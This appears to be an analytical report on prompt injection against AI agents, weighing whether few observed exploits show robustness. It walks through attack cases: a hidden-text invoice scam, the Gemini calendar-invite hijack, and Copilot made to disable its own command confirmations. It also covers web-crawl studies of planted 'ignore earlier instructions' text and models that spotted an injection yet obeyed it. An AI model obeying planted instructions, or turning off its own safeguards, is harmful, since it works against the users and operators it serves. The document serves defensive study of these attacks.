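# What the absence of observed exploits tells us about AI agent robustness

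## Prompt injection and the small number of known attacks

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. To do useful work, it has to read material that strangers can write, such as incoming email, web pages, shared documents and other people's code. Prompt injection means putting instructions into what a model reads so that it acts against the wishes of the people who run or use it. Researchers have shown since 2022 that this works on one product after another, but reports of criminals doing serious damage with it have been much scarcer. Whether that scarcity is evidence that agents resist attack depends largely on what people have been counting.

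### One stream of text

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model receives a block of text containing the task and writes a request, such as opening the newest email. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the block. The model then processes the whole block again, including the email, and writes its next request. This repeats until the task reaches a stopping point.

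The problem starts with that block of text, which holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the tools' output in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Developers use tags to mark which parts come from the user and which come from a tool, and training is supposed to teach the model to treat tool output as information and not to follow instructions in it.

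In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much models rely on tags to identify the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which tag a passage carried. When they applied the classifier to planted commands, it identified a command phrased like a user's as user text, even though the command was tagged as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where it was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

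Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may ignore a planted command. It may recognise the text as web-page content, which would protect it whatever the wording. Or the wording may resemble attacks in its training data, in which case a new wording may get through. A failed attack looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model would resist a differently worded one. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on memorised patterns.

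SQL injection is a similar, older flaw in ordinary software. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, treats the two flaws as alike because in both, data and instructions share a channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous because it implies that the same fix would work for both. A programmer can tell a database in advance which part of a query is data, and the database will then never run that part as a command. A language model has no such setting, because it only predicts the next token. David C suspects that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he advises developers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable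 deputy", a helper that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the unwanted instructions. In January 2024, for example, customers of the delivery firm DPD found that its customer-service chatbot would swear on command, and DPD switched it off. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instructions in content that the agent will read later, while doing a job for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) was an early description of the indirect form and showed it working against Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4. NIST points out that the person harmed by indirect injection is often the user, who did nothing wrong.

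The survey *SoK* (2026) formalizes the distinction between direct and indirect injection. It writes the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the set of data segments (web pages, tool outputs, retrieved documents, stored memories). An injection is direct if the attacker's text x is in u and indirect if it is in one of the segments of d. The attacker wants the x that gives the highest probability of a response serving the attacker's goal. The definition uses a probability because a model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so an attack that failed once may work later. The definition also concerns the best text that anyone could find, which may be much more effective than what real attackers bother to write.

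### A planted invoice

Suppose that Marta, who runs a small joinery, lets an email assistant sort her post, file her invoices and keep her list of suppliers' bank details up to date. (Marta and everything that happens to her are invented.)

A fraudster emails Marta a PDF that looks like an invoice from her timber merchant. At the foot of the page, in type too pale for a person to notice, he has added a sentence asking any software that reads the document to replace the merchant's account number with his own. The attack has been planted but hasn't affected Marta yet, and it may never do so, because her spam filter may catch the message or she may deal with that week's post herself.

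On Monday Marta asks the assistant to go through the inbox, and it opens the PDF. The fraudster's sentence is now in the same block of text as her request.

The assistant may ignore the sentence, warn her, or obey it and change the number, perhaps after asking her to confirm an "updated supplier record", which she approves without looking. Recognising the danger doesn't guarantee that the assistant will avoid it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites an experiment by Dong and colleagues on a small model, Qwen3-8B. It covered 634 turns in which the model had encountered a planted instruction and a probe had detected traces of it in the model's internal activity. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

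The harm comes three weeks later, when Marta pays £1,800 into the wrong account. If her bank had checked the payee's name and blocked the transfer, nobody would have lost any money, even though the assistant had obeyed the fraudster.

Detection takes longer still. The merchant rings about an unpaid bill, and Marta finds the wrong number in her list. She first thinks she mistyped it, then that someone has got into her mailbox. To find the real cause, she would have to find the assistant's log, see that the number changed straight after the assistant read a particular PDF, and then notice the pale sentence at the bottom of that PDF, and most people would stop well before that.

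Marta reports the incident to her bank, which correctly records it as invoice fraud. The case will not appear in a count of prompt injection attacks unless somebody also tells the company that makes the assistant or publishes an account of what happened.

### What counts as an attack

The vulnerability in this story is the assistant's tendency to act on instructions in attachments, combined with its permission to edit bank details. It existed before the fraudster wrote the invoice. If a researcher sends the same kind of invoice to her own mailbox and films the account number changing, she has produced a demonstration. This proves that the attack can work, but not whether any criminal has used it.

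An attempt is one occasion on which an agent reads content that someone planted to hijack it, whether or not it obeys. A planted invoice in the spam folder doesn't count until the agent reads it. If the agent obeys, the attack is successful. Gupta and Tembey insist on keeping attempts and successes separate. They gave two open-weight models 2,000 injected texts each and counted only visible, material compliance as success. Qwen3.6 complied with 800 and Gemma 4 with 569, a difference that counting attempts alone would miss. These rates are a poor measure of everyday risk, because the researchers deliberately replaced some failed attacks with variants that worked.

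An exploit here means a successful attack by a real adversary, though security people also use the word for the code or text that carries out the attack. An observed exploit is one that somebody detected and reported. Marta's loss is an exploit from the moment the assistant changes the number, but it will probably never become an observed one.

Official records of ordinary software flaws define exploitation differently. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains the criteria for inclusion. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count as exploitation, but failed attacks do, including those on machines that turned out not to be vulnerable and those on honeypots, the decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers. Under that rule,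 injected instructions in an invoice would count as exploitation even if the assistant read and ignored them. This report would call that only an attempt, so comparing the two kinds of figures takes care.

Attacks carried out with AI are different from attacks on AI agents. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security firm Symantec had found an AI agent designed to run a whole cyber-attack without human intervention. That kind of agent is the attacker's own tool, whereas in Marta's case a stranger turned her own assistant against her. The two kinds of attack can overlap. The fraudster might have had a chatbot draft his pale sentence, and the case would still be an attack on an agent. But a surge in attacks carried out with AI would not be evidence of how well assistants like Marta's resist planted text.

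### The puzzle as people saw it in 2025

In August 2025, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, three researchers showed that they could hijack Gemini, Google's AI assistant, by hiding instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When one of them asked Gemini to summarise the week's events, the instructions entered its context and caused it to turn off the lights, open the shutters and switch on the boiler in a flat in Tel Aviv. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes 14 such attacks by the team, some of which stole email or started video calls.

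Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google, told the magazine that malicious hackers had not exploited these flaws and that real-world prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". He also objected that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks also worked through an email subject line or a document title. Google had known of the findings since February and had by then added several defences, including more requests for user confirmation.

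That same month, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger was publishing one report a day on such flaws. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarised the first fifteen, which covered ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules, among others. Rehberger had spent $500 testing the coding agent Devin and found no protection against planted instructions. Such instructions could make Copilot edit its own settings file so that it no longer asked the user before running a command. Claude Code asked before running most commands, but a few network look-ups were approved in advance, and an attacker could use them to send data out. Some vendors fixed the flaws Rehberger reported, but many did not do so within the 90 or 120 days he allowed. Willison thought most of the unfixed flaws were ones where a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

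Yet little harm seemed to result. In September Willison (2025) told *The Economist* that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", though he thought a costly case was only a matter of time. Steve Newman wrote in Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* that he knew of no attacks outside controlled tests, apart from some clumsy cases of research papers with hidden text asking AI tools for a favourable review. By the definitions above, those were real attempts wherever a reviewer's software read the text, even if there was little to gain.

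These remarks are similar in tone but address different things. Wen was talking about the number of attacks, Willison about the size of the losses, and Newman about the cases he knew of. None of them claimed that agents had withstood many attacks. Willison and Newman clearly believed that agents were vulnerable, and thought the small number of known attacks was consistent with that.

Lists of incidents are not a reliable count of criminal attacks, because they also include demonstrations. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the Gemini work as *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), and the AI Incident Database includes the Wired article among its reports. Anyone who counted such entries as criminal attacks would have recorded one when, by Wen's account, there had been none.

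Researchers continue to demonstrate successful attacks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which participants successfully attacked each of 13 leading models at least once. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that real attackers had also hidden text on live websites to try to make agents send cryptocurrency.

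Four explanations could account for the small number of observed exploits, and more than one may hold at once. Agents may be robust, with assistants receiving invoices that contain planted instructions but nearly always ignoring them. Attackers may have little incentive to learn a new technique because ordinary fraud pays well enough. Deployment may be limited, so that few people yet have an assistant that both reads strangers' invoices and can change where payments go. Or detection may be poor, so that money does go missing but users blame a typing error.

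## When seeing no exploits is evidence of robustness

Of these four explanations, only robustness would be good news about the agents themselves. There could be just as few observed exploits even if agents obeyed half of what strangers told them. In an essay that Willison quoted that December, Johann Rehberger wrote that organisations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Each time a company lets an agent act on untrusted text and nothing goes wrong, the company finds it easier to drop the next human check.

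The inference isn't always a confusion, though. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. People have observed few successful attacks on AI agents.
2. Capable attackers have tried often.
3. If attacks had succeeded, a good share of the successes would have come to light.
4. The agents, their attackers and the work people give them will stay much as they are.

So agents are robust, meaning that an attempt has a low chance of succeeding, now and in the near future.

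If incentives are weak or deployment is limited, attackers have probably not tried often, and if detection is poor, successful attacks go unnoticed. The premise about stable conditions matters because people who use this argument usually want to know whether to give an agent access to a mailbox next month, and they care about last year's agents only as a guide to that decision.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't prove robustness, because attackers could have tried often, where observers could see them, and failed by chance. The premises do make robustness more likely, but how much more likely depends on numbers.

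### Absence of evidence

Doctors face a similar problem when a clinical trial finds no significant difference between treatments. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared a drug with an injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers reported a calculation that called for 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. Even if one treatment had been better by the margin they cared about, a trial that small had only a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

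Several such results together aren't necessarily reassuring. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a statistically significant effect, yet the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Similarly, two dozen software companies could each report no hijacked agents because each had faced too few attacks to expect one to succeed. When someone says there is no evidence that A causes B, Altman and Bland advise first asking whether there is any information at all.

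Taken literally, however, their title is too strong. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence* (2009), examines the slogan using likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a report of a hijacked agent is more probable if agents are fragile than if they are robust. Under each hypothesis, the probability of a report and the probability of no report add up to one. The absence of a report is then more probable if agents are robust, so it is at least slight evidence of robustness. Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, as saying that absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence.

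Seeing no exploits is not evidence of robustness if the method of looking could not have found any. Sober discusses the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman whose net has holes so wide that small fish always escape. The fisherman will catch only large fish whether or not the lake is full of small ones, so his catch has the same probability either way and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Similarly, a company that keeps no record of what its agent read before it acted would see no exploits whether or not any had occurred.

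Most real cases lie in between. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered truthfully, burglary is at least rare there. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence of that if only 10% answered.

Not everyone accepts that probabilities settle the matter. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer points out that geologists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any. He thinks this is legitimate because it gives them a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses on which the main one depends. The absence of observed exploits can help security researchers in the same way, by leading them to ask whether anyone attacked and whether anyone would have noticed. But somebody deciding whether to trust an agent with bank details needs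 a reason to believe it is robust, not just a reason to investigate whether it is.

### Attempts, successes and reports

A simple model shows how much the silence is worth. Let n be the number of attempts in some period, s the share of attempts that succeed, and d the detection probability, which is the chance that someone notices a success, recognises it as prompt injection and reports it. The expected number of observed exploits is then

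λ = n × s × d.

If 1,000 assistants read an invoice like Marta's, 5% of them follow its instructions, and one victim in ten works out what happened, the public record should contain about five cases.

The actual number of observed successes will vary by chance. If attempts are independent and observed successes are rare, this number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. Here λ = nsd, so the probability of observing none is e^(−nsd).

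If s is 5% for fragile agents and 0.1% for robust ones, observing zero exploits favors robust agents over fragile ones by a likelihood ratio of e^(−0.001nd) / e^(−0.05nd) = e^(0.049nd).

| Attempts (n) | Detection probability (d) | Chance of no reports if agents are fragile | Chance of no reports if agents are robust | Ratio in favour of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0000000014% | 61% | 4 × 10¹⁰ to 1 |
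| 1,000 | 0.01 | 61% | 99% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 95.1% | 99.9% | 1.05 to 1 |

The same finding of no known exploits can be strong or weak evidence of robustness, depending on how many attempts were made and how likely each success was to be noticed. With 1,000 attempts and an even chance of noticing each success, fragile agents should have produced about 25 reports, so seeing none favours robustness by about 40 billion to one. With ten attempts and a one-in-ten chance of noticing, fragile agents would have produced only 0.05 reports on average, so seeing none is unsurprising. Someone who initially thought robustness and fragility equally likely would then be only 51% confident in robustness.

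The ratio depends only on the product of n and d, which is effectively the number of attempts whose success people would have noticed. A ratio of 20 to 1 takes about 61 such attempts. That means roughly 610 attempts in total if people notice one success in ten, and roughly 6,100 if they notice one in a hundred.

The argument's first premise refers to "few" exploits, which is weaker than "none". Each observed exploit divides the ratio in favour of robustness by 50 (0.05/0.001). If there were 1,000 attempts and people noticed half of all successes, the evidence would still favour robustness by nearly 900 million to one after a single observed exploit. If there were only ten attempts and people noticed a tenth of successes, seeing no exploits would be very weak evidence of robustness, but seeing one would favour fragility by about 48 to 1.

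These ratios also hold only if attempts are independent, which is doubtful when attackers copy each other. Suppose the 1,000 attempts consist of ten wordings sent to 100 agents each, and that any given wording either always works or never does. If 5% of possible wordings work, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If 0.1% work, it is 99%. The ratio falls from 40 billion to less than 2 because the attackers have tried only ten different wordings. Actual agents are less uniform than this, since the same text can fail on one run and work on the next. But if Ye and colleagues are right that defences rely largely on memorised patterns, then the failure of a thousand copies of a familiar attack is poor evidence that an unfamiliar one would fail.

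### An upper limit on the success rate

The choice of 5% and 0.1% was arbitrary. It is also possible to ask what is the highest success rate that the silence leaves plausible. By the usual convention, this is the value of s at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing nothing. Setting e^(−nsd) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives nsd = ln 20, which is very nearly 3. The 95% upper bound on s is therefore about

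3/(n × d).

When every event comes to light, d is 1 and the bound is 3/n, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above 3%, with 95% confidence. When a drug is reported to have no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. These questions correspond to n and d.

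If agents faced 1,000 attempts and half of all successes were detected, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. With ten attempts and a one-in-ten chance of detecting each success, the formula gives 300%, so it sets no bound. Even agents that obeyed every planted instruction would have had a 35% chance of showing no detected exploits.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) criticise the rule of three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They consider a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and hardly anyone would expect the new one to be ten times worse. Winkler and colleagues started with a prior belief centred on the old agent's record, updated it on the 167 patients, and got an upper limit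 of 0.11%. They also tried several priors that statisticians regard as neutral, and got limits ranging from nearly zero to 1.8%. When the count is zero, the data are too weak to outweigh the analyst's prior belief.

Prior knowledge about AI agents is not all reassuring. Someone who knows that competitors broke all 13 models in CAISI's competition has reason to assume initially that attacks succeed fairly often, at least when the attackers are skilled, and should need a longer run without exploits to be convinced that an agent is robust.

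Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating the upper bound as a cautious estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The "conservative" figure made the result look less worrying than it was. Similarly, an analyst who used too high a value for s to estimate the number of attempts from a few confirmed exploits would make the campaign look smaller than it was.

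We rarely know n and d for an AI agent, but Fernando Irarrázaval ran a test in which both were fairly clear. He put a secret in the files of an assistant running on OpenClaw, published its email address and invited people to make it leak the secret. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. Willison reported in June 2026 that about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and nobody had succeeded. A bounty gave any winner good reason to come forward, so d was presumably close to 1.

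With no successes in 6,000 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt. If 5% of attacks succeeded, the agent would have leaked the secret about 300 times. At 0.1%, the rate of the "robust" agents above, it would have leaked the secret about six times, and the chance of no leaks would have been about one in 400. This is good evidence of robustness, and Willison took it as a sign that the laboratories' training against injection was working. He still advised against deploying an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

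The 0.05% bound applies to the attacks people sent. If the 6,000 emails contained only 300 distinct ideas, the bound would be nearer 1%. Irarrázaval (*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, 2026) thinks an attacker who patiently exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. He also suspects a weaker model would have given in. The agent was very wary; when someone sent it a screenshot of its Hacker News ranking, it replied that congratulations might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. The test doesn't show whether an assistant would be as wary in a mailbox full of genuine invoices.

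### One count and three unknowns

Outside such tests, people usually know only how many exploits have been observed. That number depends on the product of n, s and d, and very different values of the three can give the same product.

| Situation | Attempts (n) | Success rate (s) | Detection probability (d) | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust agents | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Few attacks | 10 | 50% | 10% | 0.5 |
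| Poor detection | 1,000 | 5% | 1% | 0.5 |

The chance of seeing no exploits is 61% in each situation, so someone who thought all three equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards, however carefully they checked the count. "Few attacks" here covers both weak incentives and limited deployment. The three quantities aren't fully independent, because attackers may give up when their attacks keep failing.

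A rough guess at the missing numbers is of limited use, because even a small chance that detection is very poor can greatly weaken the evidence. In the earlier example, with 1,000 attempts and d at 50%, seeing no exploits favoured robustness by 40 billion to one. Now suppose an analyst is 99% sure of that value of d but allows a 1% chance that it is really 1%. If agents are fragile, the overall chance of seeing no exploits is 0.6%, nearly all of it from the possibility that d is 1%. If agents are robust, the chance is still 61%, so the ratio drops to about 100 to 1. With a 50% chance that d is 1%, the ratio drops to 2.6 to 1. After a few hundred attempts, a better estimate of d would therefore add more than further attempts with no observed exploits.

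Drug regulators have long faced this problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance endorses the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, where the number of patients is known, but advises against calculating frequencies from the reports that doctors and patients volunteer once a drug is on sale. A list of AI incidents is much more like those voluntary reports than like a trial, because both the total number of attempts and the proportion of successes that reach the list are unknown.

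### Long runs without failure

An operator who knew how many times attackers had tried to exploit an agent, and who would have noticed every success, would still have to predict the agent's future robustness from its past record. Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have thought about this problem for decades, and their conclusions are discouraging even without attackers.

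Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a person may conclude when a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed that failures occur at some constant but unknown rate, and that the person begins with no opinion about that rate. The probability that the program runs for a further t hours without failing is then

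t₀/(t₀ + t).

Judged on testing alone, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of getting through the next 10,000. The standard for some aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. By the same reasoning, engineers would have to test such a system for 10⁹ hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years, to have even odds that it would survive another 10⁹. Littlewood and Strigini accept that someone with strong prior beliefs could be confident sooner, but those beliefs would need a scientific basis, and most of the confidence would come from them rather than from the test.

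If we count attempts instead of hours, the 6,000 failed emails to Irarrázaval's assistant would give an even chance that the next 6,000 also fail. Those odds may be good enough for an assistant that files newsletters, but they would be too low for one that makes payments.

Even this modest conclusion holds only if future conditions resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody at the time knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A mechanical engineer can test a beam under more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it is safe under less. Software has no comparable scale of stress because it tends to fail on specific, unobvious combinations of inputs. An agent that has ignored planted text on web pages for a year may behave differently when its owner connects it to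 a shared calendar.

Failure-free running is also weaker evidence once the product changes. After a repair, engineers can rely on the earlier running only if they are confident that the repair introduced no new fault, and gaining that confidence takes another long run. Developers of AI agents replace the whole model every few months. They can appeal to their track record with earlier models, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short track record supports little confidence. If n products from the same process have all succeeded, a person with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is five in six after four robust models.

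In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after about 20 years and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, but as tests grew, other doubts became more important, such as whether the "oracle", the check that decides whether each output was right, could be trusted. They wrote that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, and that they wished they had put more weight on how confident anyone can be in such a claim. For agents, the corresponding worry is an unreliable estimate of d.

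All of this concerns accidents. A flight-control program has to handle gusts of wind and faulty sensors, but nobody chooses these conditions to make the plane crash. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. For an engineer worried about accidents, such a fault is hardly worth repairing. But an attacker who finds out which input triggers it can cause the error whenever they like.

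The average success rate over past attempts can be a bad guide to the danger from a capable attacker. Suppose an agent resists 99.9% of attempts. Someone who sends it 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance that at least one works, and an adaptive attacker, who revises the text after each response, should do better. Once a wording works, the attacker can send it to everyone who uses the same agent, and other attackers can copy it. The recorded success rate may then jump from nearly zero to something much higher without any change in the agent. An attacker who wants to keep using the wording also has a reason to avoid notice, which lowers d just as s rises.

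### Which claims can observation refute?

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation, including a long record without exploits, can show that an arbitrary system is secure. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but security also depends on what will happen at some unspecified time in the future, so the absence of an attack may only mean that it hasn't come yet. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't prove that the password is safe, but nobody can disprove the claim that it is unsafe either.

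Herley concludes from this that security advice is lopsided. One successful attack on a system that has a safeguard refutes the claim that the safeguard is sufficient for security. To refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary, someone would have to find a system that is secure without it, but nobody can ever observe that a system is secure. New attacks can therefore add to the list of things users must do, but experience can never remove anything from it. His main examples are the rules that passwords should be long, strange, unique and frequently changed.

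The same test sorts claims about AI agents.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| No planted text will ever hijack this agent. | One successful attack |
| Someone will hijack this agent sooner or later. | None, since the attack may be still to come |
| An agent is secure only if a person confirms its every action. | None, since nobody can observe that an agent without confirmations is secure |
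| Someone will hijack this agent before July. | No success by July, provided that a success would have come to light |
| At least one in 20 attempts on this agent succeeds. | No successes in several hundred varied attempts with known results |
| Fewer than one in 1,000 attempts on this agent succeeds. | Dozens of successes in a few thousand such attempts |

Pessimists, like optimists, have a weak case here. Willison told *The Economist* that a costly attack was only a matter of time. Events could confirm that prediction but never contradict it, because he gave no date. Observation couldn't contradict David C's suspicion that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection either. Both may well be right, but a continued absence of observed exploits shouldn't count as evidence for their views, since it couldn't have counted against them.

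A system's design can sometimes rule out an attack, which a lack of observed exploits can't do. If Marta's assistant has no tool for editing bank details, planted text can't make it edit them. Herley allows for such proofs but stresses that they begin with assumptions about what an attacker can't do, and a successful attack may show that one of those assumptions was false. *Guarantees in Security (2024)* draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through such counterexamples. For example, if a vendor says that its safeguards stop planted instructions in email and a researcher gets one through in a calendar invitation, the vendor would then narrow its claim or improve its safeguards.

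Claims that a safeguard merely *improves* security are harder to test. Suppose that users whose agents ask for confirmation suffer no fewer hijackings than users whose agents don't. Herley gives several reasons why a defender of confirmations could still maintain that they improve security. They may work like lifeboats, which make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Attackers may have had an easier route and left this one alone. Or the attack may be so rare, say one victim per million users a year, that detecting a significant difference would take millions of users and several years. He proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" wouldn't make the claim testable, because anyone can say afterwards that the attackers weren't motivated enough.

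Herley's argument is sound for unqualified claims about security, but a record with no observed exploits can still be evidence of robustness. Robustness here means that a specified attacker has a low chance of success against a specified agent and set of safeguards, so it is a claim about a rate. No number of failed attacks strictly refutes a success rate of 5%, but 6,000 independent failures make that rate too improbable to reasonably believe.

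People can still protect a favourite conclusion by adjusting n (the number of independent attempts) or d (the share of successes that people notice) after the fact, but this is harder if they have to give figures. If someone believes that agents are fragile, with 5% of attacks succeeding, and accepts that there were 1,000 independent attempts and no reports, they must also believe that people notice fewer than about 6% of successes. A company could check that by planting harmless attacks in its own agents' mail and counting how many of the successful ones its security staff notice. Someone who believes that the success rate is below 0.1%, based only on the absence of reports, needs about 3,000 independent attempts if people would have noticed every success. If people notice only one success in ten, they need about 30,000 attempts by attackers at least as capable as future ones.

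## Attacks found in live systems

The argument's first premise is that people have observed few successful attacks on AI agents. Most of the large figures people cite are counts of planted text, meaning instructions that somebody has put on a web page or in an email, whether or not an agent ever read them. These counts therefore can't be used as n, the number of attempts. Reports of agents that read and obeyed such text are much rarer.

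### Instructions on the open web

The public web is the easiest place to look for planted text, because anyone can download a large part of it. Common Crawl, a web archive, publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. In April 2026 Google described a search of several of these snapshots. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the hits were articles and research papers about prompt injection, so they had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it. People then checked the results.

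Most of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had hidden joke instructions for AI readers to change their tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include extra context, or assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI readers away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of texts were written to steal data, and several were written to make agents delete the user's files, but Google judged these crude and mostly the work of individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Google saw little use of the more advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025, and suggested that attackers had so far found injection too difficult for what they gained from it.

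Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The snapshots also differ in size, and a larger one would contain more malicious text even if the web hadn't changed. Google doesn't mention correcting for this. The rise is some evidence of growing interest, but it's a poor basis for a forecast.

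For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion URLs, for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. They grouped similar matches, inspected them and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They often quote a larger figure, 15,387, which includes 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Because they searched those two specifically for pages with such phrases, the extra cases add variety but don't show how common injections are.

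The researchers sorted all 15,387 by apparent purpose. Some had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI's output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's instructions, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
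| Steal information | 13 |

Only 13 injections, about one in 1,200, aimed at theft, and nine of them just asked for the model's system prompt. In the Common Crawl data, four injections in five came from the site's own operator. An operator who tells visiting bots to answer with random numbers is usually trying to stop them copying the site, and probably doesn't care whether an email assistant can resist planted text. None of the categories covers payment fraud, although security firms have found examples of it. Such scams may be very rare, may have spread after October 2025, or may use wording that wasn't on the list.

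The texts are also highly repetitive. 54 templates account for 95% of them, and the most common one, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. The thousands of copies therefore provide evidence about only a few dozen wordings, as in the earlier example of ten wordings sent to 100 agents each. The injections are not especially new either. The Internet Archive had saved some of the affected pages a year earlier, and about two-thirds of those pages already contained an injection.

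Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these texts work. They chose a page containing each of 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four forms, making 5,200 runs in total: plain text, HTML, the server's full raw response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of the request.

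Models followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones, but the form of the page mattered more than the size of the model. When the page was given as plain text, which removes the markup that shows a passage was hidden, the rate was 8% for small models and between 2.4% and 3.4% for the other groups. On raw server responses it was 0.2%, partly because about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mostly when the page was too long for the model. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and complied anyway, for example by switching to German.

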